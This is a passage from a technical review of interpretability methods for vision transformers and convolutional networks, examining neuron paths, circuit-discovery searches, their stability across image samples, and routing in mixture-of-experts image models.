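Wang and colleagues report only the top row, where all three hypotheses make the same prediction. The truth is probably a mixture of the three. The random set is worth testing as well as the truck set because truck neurons may actively lower the zebra score. The images from other classes should include sorrels and other look-alikes, since a set of neurons could easily produce low zebra scores for trucks but high ones for any four-legged animal.

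One could also measure ordinary accuracy by running every image through all 1,000 reduced networks, taking each class's score from its own network, and predicting the class with the highest score. This would take 1,000 times as many runs, but the result would be fairly comparable with the full network's 84%.

Measuring accuracy only on the target classes is sensible for some practical purposes, such as when a device will never encounter other classes. *NuWa* (2025) describes a way to make small ViTs for devices that need to recognise only certain classes, partly by removing weights that harm performance on those classes. A claim about how the original network recognises zebras, however, also requires evidence from other images.

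### Isolation with images from other classes

In an early study of convolutional networks, *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Yu, Qin and Chen reported both kinds of accuracy for VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they ranked filters by their average activation multiplied by a gradient-based measure of their influence on the class score. They kept the top 10% of filters in each of the last six convolutional layers, or about 52 out of 512, and every filter in the earlier layers. They set the constant terms in the output layer to zero but did not retrain the network.

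The reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class and 11.0% of all other images. A network that always answered yes would have accepted 100% of both, so the chosen filters retained information that separates the classes. This is better evidence of a class-specific route than the higher accuracy alone, although the route is selective only in the later layers and keeps all the filters in the earlier ones.

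An 11.0% acceptance rate for images of other classes is a bigger problem when there are more classes. On 1,000 images from each of the ten classes, a reduced network would accept 986 images of its own class and 990 of other classes, so about half the images it accepted would be wrong. At the same rates on the ImageNet validation set, a reduced network for zebras would accept about 49 zebras and 5,500 other images. The 11.0% is also an average, so it doesn't show which images cause the errors. Each reduced network could be accepting almost every image from one similar class, or a few images from each of the other nine.

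The rates for individual classes suggest that some networks accept images more readily than others. The cat network accepted 95% of cat images, the lowest rate for any network on its own class, and 9.6% of other images, also among the lowest rates. Yu and colleagues did not compare their filter sets with random filters or with filters chosen for another class, so it is unclear how much of the separation already exists in the untouched early layers.

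Zhang provides the most thorough controls for a ViT. Zhang searched DeiT-III for a separate circuit for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The network has 74,160 nodes, which include individual feed-forward neurons and parts of the attention blocks, and a typical circuit contains about 15% of them. Zhang set all nodes outside the circuit to their average activations.

The search trains on the class's images and an equal number of others. It rewards a circuit for matching the full network's decision about whether an image belongs to the class. A circuit that labels every image "zebra" would match that decision on only about half of the images. Zhang's circuits matched it on about 90% of the test images, while random circuits of the same size matched it on at most 67.9%.

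Zhang then tested whether each circuit contains what its class depends on. Zhang first removed 70% of the network's weights without retraining, which lowered the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class) for many classes. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights inside its circuit. This recovered 93% of the lost log-probability across all classes with one standard method of choosing which weights to remove, and 81% with another.

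Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits, or among random nodes, undid at most 42% of the damage. Restoring weights outside the circuit that came from the same layers and had similar importance scores also undid at most 42%. In a stricter version that matched the layers and scores exactly, restoring weights in the class's own circuit undid 94% of the damage from the first removal method, while restoring the matched weights undid 8%. The initial damage reduced accuracy most for the American alligator, from 92% to 48%. Accuracy returned to 92% when Zhang restored weights in the alligator circuit.

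This study also shows that the flaw in class-only accuracy arises in practice. Zhang used gradients to choose which weights to restore for each class. Some of these choices made the damaged network 60 to 88 percentage points more likely to give the target label to images of *other* classes. Such a change could look like a successful repair if it were tested only on alligator images. Restoring a class's own circuit did not have this side effect.

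These results make it fairly likely that some classes depend on certain parts of a ViT more than other classes do. They are weaker evidence on whether all images of a class use the same parts, because each circuit comes from a single search over many images. The alligator circuit, for example, could combine one route for alligators in water with another for alligators on land. It also has about 11,000 nodes, far more than a neuron path.

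### The same answer from different neurons

Even a reduced network that passes all these controls may not contain the neurons that produced the original answer. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) showed how this can happen in networks that use ReLU, a function that turns negative inputs into zero. A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the answer, but if other neurons were keeping it at zero, removing them can make it active.

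A small network is enough to show the effect. Let a and b be neurons in one layer, both with an activation of 1, and let the next layer contain

c = ReLU(b) = 1

d = ReLU(a − b) = 0

If the output is c + d, it equals 1, and all of it comes from b through c. Neuron d is inactive, and removing a would not change the output. If we keep only a and d and set b and c to zero, d becomes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, and the output is again 1. The pair (a, d) therefore reproduces the output, although neither neuron contributed to it in the full network.

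To see how far this can go in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning method to fail in this way. At each step, it removes the active neurons with the least influence on the output and keeps all the inactive ones. They applied it to VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the original network.

They also tested the gate method of Wang, Su and colleagues, which was not designed to fail. When the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the selected neurons overlapped much less with the originally active ones. Wang, Su and colleagues had started their gates at 1, which probably explains why the paths they found looked meaningful.

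Khakzar and colleagues then generated images that would produce the strongest response from each reduced network. For a photograph of figs, the neurons that contributed most to the original answer produced an image with recognisable figs. Most of the sets chosen by pruning produced something like noise. Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contribution in the intact network, using integrated gradients or a similar measure, because an inactive neuron then always scores zero.

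The joint attribution score also leaves the network intact except for the chosen neurons that it varies, so it avoids the worst of this problem, although its cross terms can favour a neuron that is barely active. The problem affects the isolation experiment more, because Wang and colleagues zeroed more than 99% of the feed-forward neurons, which gave the remaining 60 very different inputs. ViTs use GELU instead of ReLU, so few neurons are exactly zero, but an almost inactive neuron can still become active when its inputs change.

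Layer normalisation adds to the difficulty because it divides the vector at each position by a measure of its size, so removing most contributions amplifies those that remain. If the size falls from 10 to 2, a surviving contribution of 1 grows from 0.1 to 0.5 after normalisation. Zhang prevented this by keeping the divisor at least as large as it would be with all nodes in place. Without this limit, the average agreement between the decisions of the unpruned DeiT-III and those of its circuits fell from 0.78 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

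To check whether a reduced network still works like the original, one can record the retained neurons' activations for each zebra photograph, first in the full network and then after zeroing the other neurons. If the label stays the same but the activations change a great deal, the reduced network computes the label differently.

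## Circuits found again from different images

Zhang's circuit for the American alligator came from one search over one set of photographs. A search over other alligator photographs might have found a different circuit, and it would then be hard to say which the network uses. Repeating the search with new photographs of the same class shows how much of a circuit depends on the choice of images.

### How Vi-CD finds a circuit

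Żukowska and colleagues ran repeated searches on ViTs with their method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). It treats a ViT as a graph of attention heads and feed-forward blocks and looks for the edges that matter to a class. To keep the search manageable, the heads in a layer share a single receiving point, so an edge can start at a particular head but can only end at the layer's heads as a group.

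The size of this graph matters for judging overlaps. In a ViT with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, a head in layer 1 has 24 outgoing edges, which go to the attention inputs of the 11 later layers, the 12 feed-forward blocks and the final scores. A head in layer 12 has 2. The average is 13, so the 144 heads have 1,872 outgoing edges in total. The feed-forward blocks add 144 and the input adds 25, which brings the graph to 2,041 edges.

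The search needs two versions of every photograph. One is the original. For the other, a segmentation model cuts out the zebra, and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background, such as more grass. Both versions run through the network, and each edge can then carry either the original contribution or the one from the zebra-free version. Let r_u(x) be what part u adds to the residual stream for the original photograph x, and let x̃ be the zebra-free version. A later part v then receives

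Σ r_u(x) over its edges in the circuit + Σ r_u(x̃) over its other edges

Vi-CD starts with every edge in the circuit and tests them one at a time. It switches an edge to the zebra-free value and measures how much the raw "zebra" score changes. If the change is below a threshold, the edge stays switched while the remaining edges are tested. Otherwise the edge goes back into the circuit. (One sentence in the appendix gives the opposite rule, presumably by mistake.) Each class has its own threshold, chosen so that the circuit keeps over 80% of the original performance. For zebras in ViT-B, it was 0.055.

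This kind of replacement disturbs the network less than setting activations to zero, because later parts still receive realistic inputs. An edge that carries only information about the grass has nearly the same value with or without the zebra, so the search discards it, but that information still reaches the rest of the network. A Vi-CD circuit is therefore the set of connections that carry the difference between a background with a zebra and the same background without one. ViTs can often identify a class from its surroundings, so some of a circuit's accuracy may come from edges outside it. Setting every edge to its zebra-free value would measure that contribution.

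### Small circuits and related classes

Each ViT-B circuit has at most 204 edges, fewer than 10% of the model's total, and keeps near-perfect accuracy on its own class. The best competing method, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Vi-CD also found small, accurate circuits in OpenCLIP, which is trained to match images with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with each class name. All these accuracies were measured only on images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that favours "zebra" for any image could score just as well.

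Circuits for related classes shared more edges than circuits for unrelated ones. In OpenCLIP, the Pembroke corgi circuit was much more similar to the Cardigan corgi circuit than to the revolver or tench circuits. The revolver circuit was most similar to the rifle and assault rifle circuits.

Some of this pattern could come from the thresholds. In OpenCLIP, Żukowska and colleagues used the same threshold for eight dog breeds, the tabby cat and the zebra, but more than twice that value for the tench. A higher threshold removes more edges, and circuits of different sizes cannot have a very high Jaccard similarity. It would therefore be fairer to compare the corgis with the zebra than with the tench.

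An intervention by Żukowska and colleagues provides some independent support. They asked OpenCLIP to choose the right caption for each harmless image, after adding words for weapons to some of the captions. The model chose a manipulated caption for 11.7% of images. Weakening the weapon-related part of the signal along the edges of a weapon circuit lowered this to about 5% for each of the three weapon classes, while doing the same along random edges lowered it only to about 9%. The circuits therefore carry more of this signal than random edges do, but a comparison with the edges of a corgi circuit would better test whether they are specific to weapons.

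### Twenty searches for the same class

To measure stability, Żukowska and colleagues ran 20 searches per class, each with a different sample of 128 photographs. ImageNet has only about 1,300 photographs per class, so two samples would share about 13 on average. The searches were nearly independent, but they found similar circuits, with Jaccard similarities of 0.6 to 0.8. At these similarities, two circuits of equal size share 75% to 89% of their edges.

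This similarity is far above the chance level for the ViT-B circuits, which is below 0.053. The published similarities for individual classes are for OpenCLIP, whose circuits may differ in size from those in ViT-B. A size difference would hardly affect the comparison, because random circuits would need to contain 75% of all edges to reach a similarity of 0.6.

Much of the similarity could still come from edges that every class needs. Suppose every circuit in the network contains all 169 edges that start at the input or at a feed-forward block, plus 35 random edges from attention heads. Any two of these 204-edge circuits would have a similarity of about 0.71, even if one were for zebras and the other for trucks.

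Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found something close to this in language models. They built circuits from attention heads and feed-forward blocks for six tasks, including addition and science questions. With one of their two methods, circuits for different tasks had an average similarity of 0.56, largely because they shared feed-forward blocks. Żukowska and colleagues, however, report that circuits of the same class were distinctly more similar than circuits of different classes. Their circuits must therefore contain more than a general core and random edges, though it remains unclear how much of each circuit is general.

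They also found a stable core, which they describe as "34.5% of all edges", that appeared in at least 90% of the searches for a class. This is almost certainly a share of the edges found at least once for a class, pooled over ten classes, rather than a share of all edges in the graph. If it were a share of the graph, the core would have 704 edges. Since each appears in at least 90% of searches, the average circuit would have at least 634 edges, or 31% of the graph. That is impossible for the ViT-B circuits described above and would fit poorly with the sparse circuits the paper reports for OpenCLIP.

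The similarities are consistent with this. Suppose the core edges appear in every search and all the other edges are equally common. If each of the other edges appears in 10% of searches, two circuits have a similarity of about 0.75, and the core makes up 84% of an average circuit. If each appears in 40%, the similarity is about 0.59 and the core makes up 57%. In both cases, most of the edges found in a single search would be core edges, even though most of the edges that appear in at least one search are not.

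The unstable edges mostly start at attention heads. In both ViT-B and OpenCLIP, most edges from a head to a later attention input or feed-forward block appeared in fewer than half of the searches. One likely reason is that a single head usually contributes less than a whole feed-forward block, so more of its edges have effects close to the threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, where 75% to 93% of the edges found for only one frequency band were attention edges, though attention edges also make up most of the graph.

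Circuit stability rose steadily as the number of photographs per search increased from 8 to 128. A circuit found from only a few images therefore represents the class poorly.

### Joining two circuits

If the circuits for two classes contain what the network needs to recognise each class, their union should be able to tell the classes apart. Żukowska and colleagues tested this in OpenCLIP with the ten classes of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. For each pair of classes, they made eight unions, each combining one circuit from each class, and tested them on images of both classes. The unions could classify these images without further training.

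This is a better test than class-only accuracy, because one reduced network has to give different answers for different images. However, Imagenette's classes were chosen to be easy to distinguish, and the edges outside the circuit still carry each photograph's background. Sky might be enough to separate a parachute from a church. A union of the two corgi circuits would be a harder test. Another useful test would run the tench and church images through a union of two other circuits, such as those for the parachute and the golf ball. If that union did equally well, the useful edges would be general.

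Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits that separate two classes, using equal numbers of images from each. Most of the edges in these circuits had already appeared in the circuits for both classes. They conclude that telling two classes apart reuses the routes for recognising each. But if most of those edges serve both the tench and the church, much of what Vi-CD finds is not specific to either class.

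The comparison somewhat exaggerates the sharing because it counts an edge as part of a class if any search for that class found it. Under the assumptions used above for the stable core, the union of 20 circuits is 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as an average circuit. Comparing only the core edges, which every search found, avoids this. When Żukowska and colleagues did so, the cores still differed between classes, and those of dog breeds overlapped most.

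### Keeping only what nearly every search finds

*Certified Circuits* turns repeated searches into a way of building the circuit. The method can use any search algorithm, and its main experiments on images select channels in ResNet-101, a convolutional network. For zebras, it works as follows:

1. Take the 50 validation photographs and delete each one with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Score every channel on the remaining photographs and select the highest-scoring fraction in each layer.
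3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each channel is selected.
4. Include a channel if its selection rate is reliably above 95%, and exclude it if the rate is reliably below 5%. In all other cases, abstain, which also leaves the channel out of the circuit.

The method comes with a guarantee about small changes to the set of photographs. If τ is the voting threshold and p is the deletion rate, the guarantee covers

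r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one photograph, and the brackets mean rounding down. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1.

The formula holds because a replaced photograph can affect a search only if it survives the deletion, which happens 40% of the time. Replacing one photograph can therefore lower a selection rate of 95% to 55% at worst, which is still a majority. With two replacements, at least one survives in 64% of searches, so the rate could fall to 31%.

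The published theorem states that the decision about each included channel stays the same after an edit, but the proof shows only that the channel keeps its majority and so cannot become an excluded one. If its selection rate fell from 95% to 55%, a new run with the same threshold would abstain on that channel, and the channel would drop out of the circuit.

Even a guarantee without this gap would cover a change to only one of the 50 photographs, whereas a new set of zebra photographs replaces all 50. Covering more edits requires deleting more photographs. A radius of 2 edits needs a deletion rate of at least 0.742, which leaves about 13 photographs per search. With 1,000 photographs per class, the researchers reached a radius of 59 and still outperformed a single search, but 59 edits are less than 6% of the set.

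The selection rates are better evidence about shared routes than the guarantee is. Two of the random subsets share only about 8 photographs on average, so a channel that appears in 95% of searches depends fairly little on which of the 50 photographs the search uses.

The resulting circuits had these class-only accuracies on ResNet-101, each at the circuit size that gave the best result:

| Test images | Full network | Single search | Certified |
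|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits were also smaller, using 34% of the channels compared with 70% for circuits from a single search. Both methods used the same 50 photographs for the search and the test, so the results don't measure accuracy on new images.

The other two rows suggest that the circuits are biased towards their own class. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and it would be surprising if removing two-thirds of a network made it recognise 94% of them for the right reasons. ImageNet-O is stronger evidence, because its images show objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. Since no label is correct for them, the 0.98 is presumably the share of images given the label of the class they were filed under, which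 would make it closer to a false-alarm rate than to an accuracy.

The gains in ResNet-101 largely disappeared in a ViT. The appendix reports results for ViT-B/16, with the 768 outputs of each feed-forward block as units instead of the 3,072 neurons inside it. On all five sets of test images, the best accuracy of the certified circuits was within about two percentage points of the best from a single search. The largest gains were on ImageNet-A and on a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and poses, where the certified circuits were also much smaller. Choosing stable units therefore seems to matter less for accuracy in this ViT than in ResNet-101, at least when the units are block outputs.

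The researchers also repeated the procedure on the shifted sets of images and compared the new circuits with those from ImageNet. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than circuits from single searches did. This is closer to the test we want, because all the photographs change. However, they compared the circuits at the size where certification had its largest lead in accuracy, which may favour certification.

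Part of the instability may come from real differences between photographs. Pictures of what the channels respond to show that, for the class "digital watch" in ResNet-101, the stable channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. Only some photographs of watches include a wrist.

### Redundancy, noise and mixed photographs

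Żukowska and colleagues interpret the imperfect overlap between their circuits as redundancy. On this view, the network has several partly overlapping routes that do the same job, and each search finds one of them. Estimation noise could also explain the imperfect overlap. A search over 128 photographs measures each edge's effect imprecisely, so some searches keep edges near the threshold and others discard them.

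Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half the mean. If the same is true of ViTs, averaging over 128 photographs leaves a standard error of 0.5/√128, or 4.4% of the mean. A search would then have about a 14% chance of wrongly discarding an edge whose true effect is 5% above the threshold, compared with 39% for a search over 8 photographs. With 128 photographs, it would almost never discard an edge 20% above the threshold. Noise of this size directly affects only borderline edges, but each wrong decision also changes the network in which the search tests the remaining edges, so errors can build up.

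Méloux and colleagues also repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. The average Jaccard similarity across three language models and three tasks was 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and most of the Vi-CD circuits would fall below that. But they warn that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally valid, because some of it may come from small samples or approximate scores.

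Some of their own results show why this warning is needed. For one task in a version of Llama 3.2, seven reasonable settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges, some of which barely overlapped. These circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs, so they don't count as alternative explanations of its behaviour.

The evidence of redundancy is firmer in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and found that many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour. They checked every possible circuit, so an unreliable search cannot explain this. The result shows that redundancy of this kind exists, but not how common it is in a ViT.

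But redundancy alone would not make the circuits differ. Suppose edges a and b can each carry the whole zebra signal. The search tests a first, discards it because switching it changes nothing, and then has to keep b. If it tests the edges in the same order every time, it will keep b every time, unless noise or a change in the photographs leads it to keep a instead. More photographs should make the result more consistent, so the rise in stability with sample size does not rule out redundancy.

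Removing edges from the full network would separate the explanations better. Suppose edge a appears only in one zebra circuit and edge b only in another. If they are substitutes, removing either alone should have little effect, but removing both should clearly lower the zebra score. If both are unimportant and were included by chance, removing both should also have little effect. If different photographs depend on them, removing a should lower the score for some photographs and removing b should lower it for others.

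Repeating the search on the same 128 photographs with the edges in a different order would also help, because any change in the circuit would then come from the search rather than the images.

Testing the stable core on its own would also be useful. If the unstable edges don't matter, the core should classify zebras about as well as a full circuit. If the unstable edges are substitutes for one another, the core should do worse, and adding those from any one search should restore most of the loss. The copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues included such a test. In their largest model, the core shared by all conditions achieved only 14% of the accuracy of a full circuit. Adding the edges unique to a single condition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on average.

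Their unstable edges therefore mattered, and different sets of them could complete the same core. Each circuit's accuracy on examples from another search in the same band was also 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own examples. This is good evidence of redundancy for one copying task in language models, and it makes Żukowska and colleagues' interpretation more plausible for ViTs. Noise probably determines which of the possible circuits a search finds.

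The choice of method can affect which circuit is found even more than the choice of images. Li and Subramani used two methods to search for circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that a single method found for different tasks. Twenty similar circuits from Vi-CD therefore show that Vi-CD is fairly consistent, but another method might consistently find different circuits.

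### Why a stable circuit may not describe each photograph

A circuit found from a batch of images may not match the edges that any single image depends on. Suppose half the zebra photographs show distant herds and depend on edge a, while the other half show close-ups and depend on edge b. Switching an edge changes the zebra score by 0.2 for the photographs that depend on it and has no effect on the others. If the search averages over the batch, each edge has an effect of 0.1, which is above the zebra threshold of 0.055, so the circuit contains both edges even though no photograph depends on both.

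Such a circuit would also be very stable, because almost every random sample of 128 photographs contains enough herds and close-ups to keep both edges. About 29% of samples of 8 contain at most two photographs of one kind, and the search then discards that kind's edge. So the rise in stability with sample size could occur even if zebra photographs used two different routes.

Averaging can also hide a route completely. If an edge had the same effect of 0.2 but in only 20% of the photographs, its average effect would be 0.04 and the search would discard it. The circuit could still pass without that edge, because it has to keep only a little over 80% of the original performance.

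Li and Subramani avoided this problem by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. Each circuit contained the 10% of units with the highest scores for that example. They then measured the share of a typical circuit made up of units that appeared in at least half of the circuits for the task. The median share was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

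The neurons that did recur were much more specific to their task than heads and blocks were. Switching off a task's recurring neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than switching off another task's did. For heads and blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points.

If ViTs behave the same way, the stability of Vi-CD's circuits is weak evidence about whether zebra photographs share neurons. An edge from the feed-forward block in layer 3 to the one in layer 9 could appear in every zebra circuit even if each photograph activated a different set of neurons in both blocks. A few neurons might recur and be specific to zebras, as the neuron-path counts suggest, even if most influential neurons varied between photographs.

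A first check could test which edges each zebra photograph depends on. For each photograph, one could start with the batch circuit, switch one edge at a time to its zebra-free value, and record which switches lower the photograph's zebra score. This would take little compute: about 10,000 forward passes for at most 204 edges and 50 photographs. The circuit describes a shared route if nearly every photograph depends on the same edges, but it combines two routes if the herds depend on one set and the close-ups on another.

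## Networks with routes built into them

Some image models contain a small trained component called a router, which sends each image or image patch to one or a few of several parallel modules. The router's choices are the route, so researchers can read it directly, without an influence score or a target label. This avoids two of the main difficulties with neuron paths.

### How a router handles one patch

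Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, introduced V-MoE, a ViT in which a "mixture of experts" replaces the feed-forward block in some layers. Each expert is itself a feed-forward block, with the usual structure and its own weights. In the version they examined most closely, every second layer has 32 experts, which makes 16 routed layers. A patch with vector x passes through one of these layers as follows:

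1. The router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, then converts the 32 scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
2. It keeps the two largest weights and sets the others to zero.
3. The two experts with nonzero weights process the patch.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the residual stream.

If a patch of zebra gets a weight of 0.6 for expert 4 and 0.2 for expert 9, the layer adds 0.6 e₄(x) + 0.2 e₉(x), where e₄ and e₉ are the functions the two experts compute. The other 30 experts have no effect on that patch.

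Routers tend to send nearly all patches to a few experts unless something prevents it. Riquelme and colleagues therefore penalised uneven use during training and capped the number of patches each expert could process from a batch. Patches above the cap skip the expert and continue along the residual stream.

This design routes each patch of an image separately. At the resolution used, each photograph has 730 positions, so every routed layer makes 1,460 assignments to its 32 experts. Most images use most of the experts in every layer. A list of the experts used would therefore be nearly the same for a zebra as for a truck, so a comparison has to account for how much weight each expert gets.

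### The depth at which routes follow class

Riquelme and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through the network and averaged each expert's weight over all the patches of a class. In the last few layers, each expert mainly processed patches from a small set of classes, but the early layers showed no such pattern. The first few routers tended to sort patches by their position in the image, perhaps because corners usually look different from centres. The routers can also use position directly, since the network adds it to each patch vector at the start.

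Like the average agreement between neuron paths, these averages could hide subgroups within a class.

To find out whether the choices matter, they took a 24-layer version and replaced one trained router at a time with a random one. Accuracy fell most when the replaced router was in one of the last two routed layers. In most earlier layers, a single random router did little harm, but randomising all the routers up to a certain depth soon did a lot of harm. The late experts are clearly not interchangeable. But the test measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether sending zebra patches to the wrong expert lowers accuracy on zebra images in particular.

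Han, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ViMoE*, routed whole images, which makes the route much easier to compare with a neuron path. In each layer, their router uses the class token to pick one of eight experts, while a ninth expert processes every image. When all 12 layers have experts, an image's route is a list of 12 expert numbers. Images of the same class mostly went to the same expert in the last two layers, but not in the shallow layers.

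Chance agreement is much higher for experts than for neurons. If the eight experts receive equal numbers of images, two random images will share an expert in an average of 12/8 = 1.5 layers, compared with 0.004 layers for randomly chosen neurons. Han and colleagues published heatmaps rather than numbers, so the actual agreement is hard to determine. If 90% of zebra photographs went to one expert in some layer, two zebra photographs would share an expert in that layer at least 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

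The lack of agreement in shallow layers may be partly due to the design. The class token seems to play little part in an ordinary ViT until the later layers, so an early router that takes only this token as input receives little useful information. But V-MoE's routers take the patches as input, and they didn't separate classes in the early layers either.

Even the late routes are too few to be specific to single classes. Accuracy on ImageNet stopped improving at about 32 to 64 possible combinations of experts, for example with eight experts in each of the last two layers (8² = 64). If the 1,000 classes were spread evenly over 64 combinations, each class would share its combination with about 15 others, and the route could supply at most 6 of the 9.97 bits needed to identify the class.

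Adding experts to the other ten layers raised accuracy only from 84.2% to 84.3%. On CIFAR-100, a model with eight experts in each of its 12 layers, but without the expert that processes every image, reached 52.9% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary ViT. Han and colleagues suggest that each expert was trained on too little data to learn well. Early processing is probably useful to nearly every class, so dividing it among experts means each has to learn the same things from fewer images.

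In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether classes that share experts are related, using large models that handle both images and text. For each of 200 classes, they listed the experts active in at least 60% of its images, then compared every pair of lists by Jaccard similarity. The overlap fell as the distance between two classes in WordNet grew, with a correlation of −0.38. The neuron-path study could have included this kind of test on its own class similarities.

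A correlation of that size accounts for about 14% of the variation in overlap, so other factors must explain much of it. Marsili and colleagues point out that some related classes with high overlap, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, look quite different. But both tend to appear in water, and this shared background could contribute to the overlap. These models also answer questions in words, so their experts may divide images differently from a classifier's.

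### Routes that follow colour and texture

A route can look specific to a class when it really follows something that the photographs of that class have in common. The clearest example comes from Tissera, Wijesinghe and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Data-Dependent Routing in Multi-Path Neural Networks*. They joined two parallel convolutional networks with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for each image. If X₁ and X₂ are the outputs of the two paths at some depth, path j continues with

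Yⱼ = g₁ⱼX₁ + g₂ⱼX₂

where g₁ⱼ and g₂ⱼ are gates. Both paths always run, so the gates change the mixture without switching anything off.

Tissera and colleagues trained such a network on 100 ImageNet classes and looked for the images that opened each gate most. One early gate responded to the colour blue. It was strongly open for most white shark photographs, which mainly show blue water, while its values varied widely for sea snakes, scorpions and hummingbirds. Counting open gates by class would have suggested a "white shark route", even though this gate was responding to the colour of the water.

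Deeper gates responded to more complex patterns, such as the bodies of snakes or the shapes and poses of birds. For example, the early gate had similar values for a hummingbird against the sky and an electric ray in water. A deeper gate had a different value for the ray, but similar values for that hummingbird and another in front of greenery. Tissera and colleagues conclude that the context the gates respond to "expands beyond just the class".

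Their design may exaggerate the role of the background. Each gate depends on the average of every feature over the whole image, so if water fills 80% of a photograph, it also supplies 80% of the average. Still, adapting the gates to the image reduced errors on CIFAR-10. A small two-path network had an error rate of 7.03%, compared with 7.89% for a network of the same size whose connections between paths had fixed strengths.

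Knowing which images reach an expert also doesn't tell us what the expert does with them. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) trained convolutional networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, without class labels. They then bypassed the router and sent every image through every expert. One expert appeared selective for deer on the first dataset, which had ten classes, but responded most strongly to grainy textures on a set of 1,854 kinds of object.

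The router's score for an expert was not linearly related to how strongly that expert responded. The four experts of one network also separated pairs of categories about equally well, even though they responded most to different features. Two photographs could therefore take different routes and still be analyzed in much the same way. However, bypassing the router gives each expert images of a kind it rarely or never received in training, so its responses to them may reveal little about how it normally works. The most stable division across ten training runs was between living and non-living things, which is far broader than a division by class.

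Class labels may not be the best way to divide images among experts. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, trained a network to reproduce sketches from five classes. Its error was about 15.7 at best with free routing, compared with 16.6 when the class label determined the expert. The free routes still correlated strongly with class (0.80), but some cats drawn as simple faces went to the expert for faces. The best free version had seven experts while the labelled version had five, which may explain part of the gap. Grouping drawings by shape is also more useful for reproducing them than for classifying them, because a classifier has to tell a cat's face from a person's.

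### Separate paths for object and background

Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, removed the fixed order of layers. Their networks have a pool of modules, each of which can be a complete transformer block with its own attention. At every step, a router sends each patch to one of the modules, which can be one the patch has already visited. The simplest image model has one fixed block, 18 modules and 11 routing steps, so a patch can take any of about 6 × 10¹³ paths. Cowsik and colleagues trained this model on ImageNet and recorded the path of every patch in the validation images.

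They found the paths interpretable. In their examples, one of the most common paths collected patches with edges, and another collected patches of flat colour. Of two much rarer paths, one collected pieces of brass instruments and the other pieces of jigsaw puzzles. Within a photograph, patches from the object, the background and the boundary between them often took different paths.

An untrained network also sent similar patches along the same path, but those patches looked nearly identical. A path full of matching patches is therefore not evidence of learning by itself. The brass instrument patches are better evidence because they look less alike. But "brass instrument" covers several ImageNet classes, and Cowsik and colleagues don't report what share of a class's patches follow any given path.

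They also tried to recover images from the routes. Starting from noise, they adjusted the pixels until the patches were likely to be routed the same way as those in a chosen photograph. The network correctly labelled the image recovered from a hummingbird, but it labelled the one from a Welsh springer spaniel "papillon", another breed of dog, and the one from a bell pepper "spotlight". The recovered dog was white instead of black, and the peppers were pink instead of yellow. In these three examples, the routes preserved the general kind of object better than its colour or exact class.

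In this model, too, most of the separation happens late. The first few routers send every input along almost the same route, so any two photographs would share that part, whether or not both show zebras.

Han and colleagues saw a similar division by content when they trained their network to label every region of a scene and routed each patch separately. In the last layer, patches showing the same kind of object mostly went to the same expert, even in different images. In these networks, late routes seem to depend on what a patch shows, and the background has its own routes.

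This affects comparisons between whole images. Suppose zebra patches go to expert A, grass to B, fence to C and trucks to D. In one photograph, a distant zebra herd fills 10% of the image and grass fills the rest. In another, a zebra's head fills 70% and a fence fills the rest. These two photographs share only 10% of their routing. A third photograph, half truck and half grass, shares 50% with the first. A whole-image comparison would therefore rate the herd photograph as more similar to the truck photograph than to the other zebra photograph, even though every zebra patch went to expert A.

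### Why an ordinary ViT may differ

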